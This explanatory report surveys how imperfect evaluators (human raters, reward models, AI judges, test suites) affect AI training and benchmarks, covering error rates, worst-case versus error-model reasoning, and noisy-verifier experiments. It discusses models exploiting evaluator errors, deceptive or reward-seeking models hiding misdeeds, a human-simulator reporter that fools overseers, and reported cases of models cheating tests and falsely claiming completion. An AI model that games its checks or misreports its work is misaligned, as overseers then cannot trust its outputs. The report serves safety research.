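# Worst-case assumptions and error models in AI oversight by imperfect evaluators

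## What does it mean to assume the worst of an evaluator, or to model its errors?

Developers use evaluators' verdicts to train and test AI systems. An evaluator is anyone or anything that scores a system's output: a person comparing two answers, a reward model (a model trained on human judgements to predict how people would score an output), a second AI system acting as judge, or an automatic checker such as a suite of software tests. A checker that decides whether an answer is correct is called a verifier. All of these make mistakes, and anyone who relies on them has to make assumptions about the mistakes nobody has found yet.

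One way to handle an evaluator's mistakes is to assume the worst. This approach, called worst-case or maximin, considers every pattern of mistakes that seems possible and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The other way is to write down an error model, which is an explicit description of how the evaluator's verdicts depart from the truth, and use it to correct or plan for the mistakes it describes. An error model can be as simple as two error rates or as detailed as a theory of what a human rater believes.

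### How scores train and test a model

A language model samples its answers, so asking it the same question eight times will usually produce eight different answers. Training on scores uses this variety, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides this training loop into four steps. First, the training program samples a batch of answers to one prompt. Second, the evaluator scores each answer. Third, the program subtracts the batch's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so that a score counts only relative to the rest of the batch. Fourth, it adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely, then moves on to another prompt.

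Suppose the evaluator accepts two of eight answers (score 1) and rejects six (score 0). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a push of about +1.73 and each rejected one a push of about −0.58. These pushes don't depend on whether the answers are correct, so if one of the two accepted answers is wrong, training still pushes the model toward it as strongly as toward the right one. If the evaluator accepts all eight, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

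When people supply the judgements, they cannot score every sample, so a model trained to imitate them usually does the scoring. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes the standard procedure: collect human judgements on some outputs, fit a reward model to them, then train the AI system on the reward model's scores. Errors can come from the human judgements or from the reward model's imitation of them.

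The same kinds of evaluator also grade finished systems, but the system is not updated afterward. One well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and writes a change without seeing the tests. It gets credit only if the changed code passes both the tests that failed because of the fault and the tests that check that everything else still works. An evaluator's mistake in training produces a worse system, whereas a mistake in testing gives people a wrong belief about the system, which may matter as much if they use the score to decide whether to release it.

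### Two error rates and one index

A false positive is a bad output that the evaluator accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. Say a verifier has graded 200 answers, and someone has worked out afterwards which ones were really correct:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 45 | 30 |
| Verifier rejects | 5 | 120 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

The false-negative rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. The false-positive rate is 30 out of 150, or 20%. Youden's index J puts the two together:

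J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70.

Equivalently, J is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, here 90% minus 20%. A perfect evaluator has J = 1. At J = 0, the evaluator accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. Below zero, it accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. In training, J is the gap between the average score of a correct answer (0.9) and that of a wrong one (0.2), and this gap is the signal available to the loop above.

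The reliability of an accepted answer depends on how often the model is right as well as on the verifier's error rates, so J alone does not measure it. In the table, 30 of the 75 accepted answers (40%) are wrong. If the model improves until 150 of its 200 answers are correct, the same verifier, with the same two error rates and therefore the same J, will accept 135 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the wrong share will drop to 7%.

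Real evaluators differ considerably in which errors they make. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Rule-based checkers mostly fail when a correct answer is written in a different form from the reference answer. A program that compares strings of characters will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, though they are the same number.

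Both rates also depend on what counts as a good output, and test suites for code show that this can be hard to define. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails, which is a false negative. The 59.4% is a share of problems, not of answers, and the sample was chosen for being hard to solve, so the figure is not the false-negative rate of the whole set.

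METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, looked for mistakes in the other direction by asking whether the maintainers of these projects would accept changes that had passed the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would reject many of them (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). For its main analysis, METR sent maintainers only the passing changes and assumed they would reject every failing one. This is a simple error model in which the tests have a false-negative rate of zero. METR defends the assumption because human reviewers had already screened the problems for tests that reject valid repairs. OpenAI's audit, published about two weeks earlier, casts doubt on the assumption, at least for the problems that models often fail. To the extent that the assumption is false, METR's method understates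 how much of the models' work maintainers would accept.

Benchmark makers have begun to advertise their error rates. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding-agent company Cognition, reports that FrontierCode's false-positive rate is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI now recommends in place of SWE-bench Verified. But the false-positive rate alone does not determine J, since a checker that rejects everything has no false positives and a J of zero.

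### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two evaluators with the same J can have very different effects on a model in training, because the effect also depends on which outputs they misjudge. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is good or bad, and systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the question or output, such as format or length.

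A teacher marking exams can make several kinds of error. Sometimes the teacher ticks a wrong answer by accident. This error is random, and nothing a pupil writes makes it more likely. If the answer key has "1/2" and the teacher always marks "0.5" as wrong, the error is a systematic false negative. Pupils who notice it will switch to fractions, which does their mathematics no harm. It is worse if the teacher gives full marks to any essay over five pages, because pupils who find out will write longer essays and get no extra marks for writing better ones.

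The essay case is an exploitable error, a term Gupta and Joshi use for a systematic false positive whose trigger the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the model as well as the evaluator. A model that never writes the triggering phrase will not be rewarded for it, just as pupils who never manage five pages will not discover the rule.

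To study the kinds separately, Egashira and colleagues took an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and damaged it in controlled ways. One version flipped verdicts at random with a fixed probability. Another rejected correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical typesetting. Others accepted near misses, or any answer that contained a chosen word, such as "Certainly" or "python". During training, they tracked the average reward from the damaged checker, which is the only reward the training process uses, and the average reward that the exact checker would have given. As the model changes, the false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant under random errors but can drift under systematic ones, since the model may learn to trigger or avoid the mistakes.

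The table of 200 answers shows how far the error rates can drift. Suppose all 30 false positives contain the word "Certainly", and the verifier accepts anything containing it. If the model learns to put the word in every answer, the verifier will accept every answer. The false-positive rate goes to 100%, the false-negative rate to zero, and J falls from 0.70 to 0. Even a careful measurement of J before training would not have revealed this risk, which is one reason researchers have come to think that the kind of error matters more than its rate.

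Human errors don't divide neatly into random and systematic ones. Slips from boredom or haste are the closest to random, but Casper and colleagues point out that even these can be correlated across raters. Raters who see only part of a situation err systematically. In an experiment they recount, people used two-dimensional images to judge a robot hand as it tried to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because the two movements looked alike in the images. People can also be misled by wrong answers that sound confident, and training on their approval then rewards sounding confident.

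### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a developer must decide how far to trust an evaluator whose errors are partly unknown. The developer has three options. A bold policy (a "policy" is a model's way of acting) follows the evaluator's scores fully. A moderate policy follows them partly. The third option is to leave the scores unused. This example assumes that the evaluator's errors either are harmless or favour bad outputs, and the values below are invented.

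| Option | Errors harmless | Errors favour bad outputs | Worst value | Largest regret | Expected value at a 10% chance of the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold policy | 10 | −20 | −20 | 20 | 7 |
| Moderate policy | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

*Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019) describes the general form that decision theorists give such problems. It starts from a set of available actions, a set of possible states of the world (the "state space") and a function w(c, s) that gives the value of action c in state s. For the developer, a state is an error pattern, a full account of which verdicts are wrong. Nearly everyone agrees that one should drop an action if another does at least as well in every state and better in some, but this rules out none of the three options. Among the actions that remain, Manski writes, "there is no clearly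 best way to choose", and decision theory offers several rules.

The maximin rule is to take the action c whose worst value, the minimum of w(c, s) over all s, is highest. The worst values are −20, −1 and 0, so the maximin action is to do nothing.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best that anyone could have done in the same state. If the errors are harmless, the best available value is 10, so the moderate policy falls short by 4 and doing nothing by 10. If the errors favour bad outputs, the best value is 0, and the bold policy falls short by 20 and the moderate one by 1. The rule takes the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. That is the moderate policy, with 4. (A developer willing to randomise could do slightly better by taking the bold policy with a chance of 3 in 23 and the moderate one otherwise, which brings the largest expected shortfall down to about 3.5.)

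Expected value weights each state by its probability. With a 10% chance of the bad case, the bold policy is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, the moderate policy 5.3 and doing nothing 0, so the bold policy is best. The result is quite sensitive to that 10%. If p is the chance of the bad case, the bold policy is worth 10 − 30p and the moderate one 6 − 7p, and the two are equal at p = 4/23, or about 17%. Above that, the moderate policy is best until p reaches 6/7, or about 86%, above which doing nothing is best.

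The three rules therefore lead to three different choices from the same table. Only expected value needs a probability, which an error model can supply.

They differ, however, in how they use evidence. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a person with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another loses 1 unit whether or not it is defective. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Under maximin, the person should throw the ladder away, even after a favourable test. Suppose the test is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. If the ladder is defective, someone who follows the test loses 1.45 units on average, which is worse than the certain loss of 1. Savage thought this absurd, and preferred to apply the minimax idea to regret (which he called "loss"). Throwing the ladder away without a test has a maximum regret of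 2, compared with 0.45 for following the test, so the test is well worth having.

### The worst case over what?

Testing doesn't change the maximin choice in the ladder example because a fallible test, however good, leaves it possible that the ladder is sound and possible that it is defective. An inspection that could rule out a defect altogether would change the choice, since the worst remaining case would be a sound ladder. The worst case therefore depends on which possibilities are in the set being considered. Manski describes this set, the state space, as ultimately subjective, but adds that data can sometimes eliminate members of it.

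In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out such a set for AI training. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so every rejected answer is wrong, but an accepted answer may be right or wrong. Ten accepted answers allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of right and wrong answers, and in the worst case all ten are wrong. More verdicts from the same verifier on those ten answers rule out none of these possibilities. An audit that establishes whether one accepted answer is right rules out half of the remaining possibilities. After four audits that find three right answers and one wrong one, 64 possibilities remain, and in the worst case three of the ten answers are right.

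An error model rules out possibilities faster than auditing does. If we assume that at most two of the ten accepted answers are wrong, only 56 possibilities remain before any auditing (one with no errors, ten with one and 45 with two), and the worst of them has eight right answers. But the assumption may be false. If three answers are wrong, the true pattern is not among the 56, and a guarantee that holds for all 56 may not hold for it. Auditing avoids this risk as long as the auditor is right.

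This is why Manski insists on judging a model-based decision by how it performs across all the states one believes possible, not just those the model allows. Other methods start with a model, add everything within some distance of it, and guard against the worst case in the enlarged set. Manski observes that the enlargement is often modest compared with the strength of the assumptions it is meant to relax.

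The 10% in the developer's table can be treated similarly. Perhaps it came from twenty earlier projects, two of which went badly. Treating such an estimate as the truth, which Manski calls "as-if optimization", leads to the bold policy here. But two cases in twenty are weak evidence, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of a project going badly runs from about 1% to 32%. A more cautious developer could compare the policies by their worst expected value over that interval, an intermediate rule that statisticians call Γ-maximin. At 32%, the bold policy has an expected value of 0.4 and the moderate one about 3.8, so this developer would choose the moderate policy.

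The two approaches are the ends of this scale. If the interval is a single number, the rule is to maximize expected value under a fully specified error model, and if it runs from 0 to 100%, the rule is plain maximin. In between, the developer's choice in this example depends only on the upper limit. The developer should be bold if that limit is below about 17%, be moderate if it is between about 17% and 86%, and do nothing if it is higher.

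## Why would anyone assume the worst of the evaluator?

A developer who has seen two out of twenty projects fail needs a special reason to plan as if the next one will certainly fail. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have offered several. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) sorts these reasons and warns that people often confuse them, even though they justify different things.

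You might assume the worst because you expect a bad outcome, either because something may be optimising against you or because most of the possibilities you are drawing from may be bad. Even if bad cases are unlikely, you might work on them because you want a solution that holds in every setting or because your effort may make the most difference there.

### How selection makes rare errors common

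Imagine that an AI system proposes plans, a judge scores them, and the developer carries out the plan with the highest score. One plan in a thousand is bad, but the judge scores it above everything else. A plan picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. If the judge compares n plans, it will choose a bad one whenever the n plans include at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^n.

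| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

This judge could have almost perfect error rates. If half of all plans are bad and it makes no other mistakes, its false-positive rate is 0.2% and its Youden index J is 0.998. If its mistakes were ten times rarer, the chance of at least one among 5,000 plans would fall to 39%, but with 50,000 plans it would still be above 99%.

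The result depends on the judge scoring the bad plans highest. If the judge instead gives them the same top score as the good half of the plans and breaks ties at random, the chosen plan is one of these bad plans about one time in 500, and comparing thousands more plans doesn't change that.

Training can have the same effect gradually. If a behaviour starts out in 0.1% of a model's outputs and each round of training doubles its odds, it will appear in about half of the outputs after ten rounds and in 99% after seventeen.

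Shlegeris argues that even if only a tiny share of an AI's possible actions would be disastrous, that is no reason for comfort. Suppose ten smart people check the proposals of a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers don't share) for hidden dangers. He expects that the AI will probably come up with something bad that they miss. Anyone who disagrees has to argue that nothing is selecting for bad actions, that no such actions exist, or that the AI couldn't find them. Shlegeris thinks developers in this situation should search hard for systems that they can strongly argue are infallible.

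### Training is not an adversary

A misaligned AI will use any gap it can find in the developer's checks, so closing nine gaps out of ten achieves little. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters, isn't an adversary trying to produce a dangerous model. The risk from training therefore depends on how common misaligned models are among those it could produce, because a model that nobody trains can't do any harm. If half of the possible models were aligned, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The training process is easy to mistake for an enemy, and Shlegeris admits to having done so until just before writing the post.

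Training selects for high scores, but only where scores differ, so this is consistent with the table above. A bad behaviour that scores better than honest work will spread. A model that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards gets the same scores as a good model, so selection doesn't make it more likely, just as it doesn't favour the bad plans when they tie with good ones. Selection would favour such a model only if it had some further advantage, such as a readiness to give raters answers that match their mistaken beliefs.

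The argument that most possibilities are bad therefore needs separate support. Some researchers think that training can produce a deceptive model in more ways than it can produce a reliably honest one. If so, it will probably produce a deceptive one even if nothing is searching for one. This is a claim about frequencies, so disputing it means arguing about the distribution of models that training produces. A good estimate of that distribution would be an error model, and wouldn't justify ignoring probabilities.

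Researchers also disagree about whether anything is optimising against evaluators today. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models don't show very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use some models to monitor others. The post also warns that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is more worried. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) argues that penalising bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalty, and that the evidence of the last few years has made this look more likely. Such a model can be an adversary of its evaluator without any long-term plot, just by noticing which misdeeds the evaluator misses.

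### Working on bad cases without expecting them

Cryptographers routinely assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't believe this is usually true. A scheme that keeps messages private under that assumption will also work when nobody is listening, while a scheme designed for no eavesdropper may fail when there is one. If no scheme works, they learn that they have to keep eavesdroppers out by some other means. Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers can use pessimistic assumptions in the same way, to define a problem rather than to predict what will happen. The drawback is that the assumptions may turn a soluble problem into an impossible one.

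The argument from effort is more quantitative. Suppose the chance of catastrophe, p, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, falling as alignment research progresses relative to the difficulty of the problem. The slope of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. A small amount of progress therefore does about 25 times as much good in a world where p is 50% as in one where it is 1% or 99%. This supports pessimistic assumptions only for people who think catastrophe is unlikely, since those who think it likely should work on worlds that are better than they expect. Even for the first group, if the 1% world is more than about 25 times as probable as the 50% world, working on the 1% world does more good in expectation.

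Shlegeris also argues that many unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial risk. A terrorist who joins the team of raters and poisons the training data is unlikely to cause a disaster, but there may be a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If each has a 0.5% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 39%. That would justify having some people work on ruling them out one by one, but not believing that any particular one will occur.

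### The search for counterexamples

ARC wants a solution that works in every setting, and it built its research approach around that goal. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes the approach as alternating between thinking of an alignment method and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails, with one such story being enough to reject the method.

In the first example, human feedback, an AI predicts what its cameras will show if it carries out a plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans they would rate highly. The AI may understand the world better than the raters do, and find a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to make the cameras show a convincing but false scene. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, but the method only required the story to be plausible.

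*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this into a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training an AI to report what it knows, and a "breaker" looks for a case in which the method fails. In the running example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that people watching the video see nothing wrong. To predict the video, the AI must somehow take the theft into account, so in a sense it knows about the theft. The builder wants a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions truthfully.

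The builder first proposes training the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers. The breaker replies that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, puts what the AI knows into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when something fools the person, which is when the developer needs the truth.

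Next, the builder has a person operate the vault, try tricks that other people would miss, and label the results. A reporter that copies an ordinary observer will then make mistakes in training. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks for every trick a human could think of. This reporter gets the training cases right but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

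The builder uses AI assistants to extend human knowledge. The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with much less compute than any process that also helps people understand it. With a similar amount of compute, the guard would still contain knowledge that its supervisors lack.

The breaker can use unlikely cases, as long as the AI clearly understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues defend allowing unlikely cases by pointing out that a method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, since finding one failure on paper takes less time than learning how a method behaves in practice.

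One objection is that the breaker's imaginary AIs are too simple, because no real neural network reasons so neatly. Christiano answers that a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on messy reasoning. This seems right for methods meant to work on any model. It is less convincing if real training happens to favour honest reporters. Experiments could reveal whether it does, but the game doesn't count such evidence. ARC conceded in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the failures "may or may not come up in practice". Losing the game shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but the method might still succeed.

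### From counterexamples to probabilities

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current programme centres on estimating the probability that a model will behave catastrophically. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, describes a plan to make this estimate by analysing the model's internal workings, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

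Testing alone can't provide such an estimate when failures are rare. If a billion test runs produce no failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in a billion (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean up to 3,000 failures in a trillion uses. That bound also assumes that the uses resemble the tests. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton says the main reason to care about such tiny probabilities is that they can rise a great deal when the inputs change.

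ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The 2026 account illustrates this with a function that equals +1 for some whole numbers and −1 for others, depending on how many prime factors they have. If someone wants to estimate its average over about a billion numbers, and checks 1,000 whose values add up to 40, the usual estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. That estimate relies on the unchecked numbers being like the checked ones. ARC instead starts from an argument about the function itself, that +1 and −1 are about equally common and that knowing one value doesn't help predict another. The unchecked values are therefore estimated to add up to zero, and the estimated average is 40 divided by a billion, or practically zero.

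The alternative estimate is only as good as the argument behind it, and according to the account it could be terrible. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate goes wrong, some structure explains why, and that researchers can find that structure and add it to the argument. In this report's terms, this is an error model built from the AI system's internals.

ARC takes a worst-case attitude to the model and an ordinary statistical one to the world around it. For example, to learn how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, ARC would collect a sample. Training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has optimised users' habits in that way unless someone has poisoned the data. This distinction follows quite closely from Shlegeris's point about being optimised against.

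Christiano's odds are also more modest now. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. In 2026 he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, though the two figures measure different things because only the second has a deadline. He also puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before that point at 20–30%, and calls ARC's approach a backup plan in case they do. The case for the work now rests on how little else would help in this unlikely scenario, rather than on a demand for certainty. This is close to the argument from effort.

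### Do raters' mistakes average out?

Raters' mistakes could cause trouble even if no AI is scheming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argues that people err in regular ways that a model can learn. The best predictor of their ratings will then also predict their mistakes, and an AI that maximises the predicted ratings will seek out cases where people wrongly give high ratings.

A common reply is that neural networks cope well with bad data, so biased ratings shouldn't lead to disaster. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered right ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 90% even with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one.

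The classifiers did so well because the random errors didn't favor any one wrong digit. With ten digits to choose from, 100 random labels include each digit about 10 times, including the right one. The clean label raises the right digit's count to about 11, and with enough images the network can detect the difference.

The experiments also included noise that favoured one particular wrong digit. Accuracy was still near 90% when the right label was slightly more common than that digit, but fell to about 50% when the two were equally common. If raters labelled 1s as 7s more often than not, a network that learned perfectly from their labels would classify 1s as 7s, and more data of the same kind would only increase its confidence.

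The two sides therefore have different errors in mind. The reply works for random errors, and for systematic errors if the right answer still ranks first. Yudkowsky is thinking of questions where most raters are wrong in the same direction, for example because they share a false belief or because nobody has time to check an answer's citations.

Digit-reading also differs from training on scores in where the inputs come from. The test images in the experiment were not chosen to fool the classifier, so 90% accuracy meant about one mistake in ten. An AI that learns from its scores has some influence over which outputs the evaluator sees, and if the evaluator mistakenly gives some outputs the highest scores, training will select for those outputs.

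It is hard to say to what extent training finds the evaluator's errors in practice. Developers usually start from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, limit how far further training can move it, and stop early. We can't infer how much harm this more limited process does from an argument about a perfect maximiser of ratings. Experiments with random and systematic errors are a better guide.

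Christiano and colleagues agree that any systematic error in the training answers favours the human simulator, which copies the error, over the direct translator, which doesn't. But they think training could tolerate a few errors if it already favoured the direct translator. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be harmless. An AI critic could point out how a rater might be wrong, and developers could discard the doubtful cases. They regarded bad data as a more tractable problem than the one that remains when every answer is correct, which is that training can still produce the human simulator.

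### Errors that get past reviewers

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the worry about selection to AI safety research itself. It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe, while people review the work and combine it into an overall safety assessment. The paper argues that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents are not scheming.

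Much of this research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. When agents learn from human approval, reviewers penalise the errors they notice, so those errors become rarer, but the errors they miss go unpenalised.

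Suppose an agent's early work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 90. After training, only 5 of the errors that reviewers can catch remain, along with all 10 that they miss. The work is much better, with 15 errors instead of 100, but reviewers now catch only a third of them. If they still believe they catch 90%, they will infer from the 5 errors they find that fewer than one got through, when 10 did. The number of hidden errors stayed the same in this example, but training on approval could also increase it if a persuasive mistake earns more approval than an honest admission of doubt.

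Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot for other reasons too. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Agents that share parameters and training data may also make the same mistakes. If ten papers each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If they all rest on a single theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%.

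In most fields, later work exposes mistaken assessments. In AI oversight, a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error, so Bowkis and colleagues think the judgement has to be right the first time.

Bowkis and colleagues have fairly strong evidence that current models produce misleading work. Given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But somebody caught these cases, so they don't show that the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers fail to look. For now, that is an inference from how training works. To test it, researchers need a better judge than the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts review work that experts can check, or having agents redo research projects whose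 results were published after the agents' training data ends.

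## Does training find and exploit an evaluator's errors?

Researchers need to know which of an evaluator's verdicts are wrong to tell whether training exploits its errors. Some deliberately add errors to an exact evaluator, as Egashira and colleagues did with their arithmetic checker. Others use an evaluator that already makes errors and identify those errors with a stronger evaluator.

### Random errors slow learning

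Suppose a model gives a bad answer to some prompt with probability p. Rad and colleagues work out how training changes p when the verifier's errors are random:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the size of the training steps, J is Youden's index and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Because the training loop divides scores by σ, the average push on a good answer exceeds the average push on a bad one by J/σ. Every factor other than J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is positive, however small, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, p rises towards one. So as long as J is positive, random errors should affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

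The last factor depends on how hard the prompt is for the model. With a perfect verifier, a model that is wrong half the time improves about 4.6 times as fast as one that is wrong 90% of the time. A model that is always wrong doesn't improve, because it never produces a good answer for training to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, then measured accuracy on 594 other problems using unaltered verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of these problems.

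| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Performance changed in the predicted direction in every row, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. But the experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same performance as clean training. At J = 0.3 the model had gained 3.2 or 1.8 points when training stopped, against 8.0 with the perfect verifier, and Rad and colleagues leave open where the curves would have ended. Even if noise only slows training, a long enough delay would leave a developer with a fixed budget with a weaker model.

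Noise can also change where training ends up. This experiment left out the penalty that developers often add for moving far from the starting model. With that penalty, training settles where the push from the scores balances the pull back towards the starting model. A smaller J weakens the push, so the model settles closer to where it began, and more training doesn't change that.

The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, and the formula offers a possible explanation. At 12.8% accuracy, a verifier whose only errors are false negatives gives few rewards, so σ is small (about 0.19) and each reward produces a large update. A verifier whose only errors are false positives rewards nearly three quarters of all answers, and σ is about 0.44. Learning should therefore start about 2.3 times as fast with the first verifier. If all prompts were equally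 hard, this advantage would disappear at 50% accuracy and reverse above it. So random false positives may do more harm than random false negatives only on tasks that the model mostly fails.

### Errors that strike together

Random errors can affect one verdict or several at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied this using basic Python problems, 374 for training and 90 for validation, each with three tests. The model, usually Qwen3 8B, wrote 16 programs for each problem, and each program's score was the share of tests it passed. The results for one problem therefore form a grid with 16 rows (programs) and three columns (tests).

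They flipped results in this grid in four ways: by single cell, by whole row, by whole column, or across the entire grid. In each case, any given result had a 10% chance of being wrong. The scores below come from the true tests.

| What flips together | Training runs | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| The entire grid | 6 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test, for all programs | 2 | 0.893 | 0.881 |
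| All tests, for one program | 2 | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Single results | 2 | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Flips that hit all 16 programs alike did little damage, while flips that hit programs separately lowered final performance by two to three points. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few runs, but a difference makes sense because the model learns from comparisons within a batch. If each program separately has a 10% chance of a flipped row, about 81% of batches contain at least one. If the entire grid flips 10% of the time, 90% of batches are clean, and they outweigh the other 10%, which push the model in exactly the wrong direction.

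On average, flipping the grid with probability f multiplies the push by 1 − 2f, which is also the value of J. With 20% flips the push is still 60% as strong as in clean training, and with 30% flips it is 40% as strong. Plesner and colleagues compared the average of two late measurements with clean training, and found these changes:

| Chance of a flip | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
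| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The paper's title fairly describes the point estimates, but the intervals are also consistent with a loss of nearly three points at 20% flips and more than four at 30%. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. In addition, a program without a proper code block lost 0.25 points, and the noise did not affect this penalty. At 50% flips the tests carried no information, yet the model's best score averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. Some of the improvement in every run may therefore have come from learning to submit a complete answer.

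These flips were also less harmful than most real errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new ones each time a problem came up, so a wrong program that was rewarded once would not reliably be rewarded again.

A more realistic experiment replaced the unit tests with AI judges that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The model's best score was 0.900 with the true tests, 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters, and 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion. With the smaller judge, the true score peaked early and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising.

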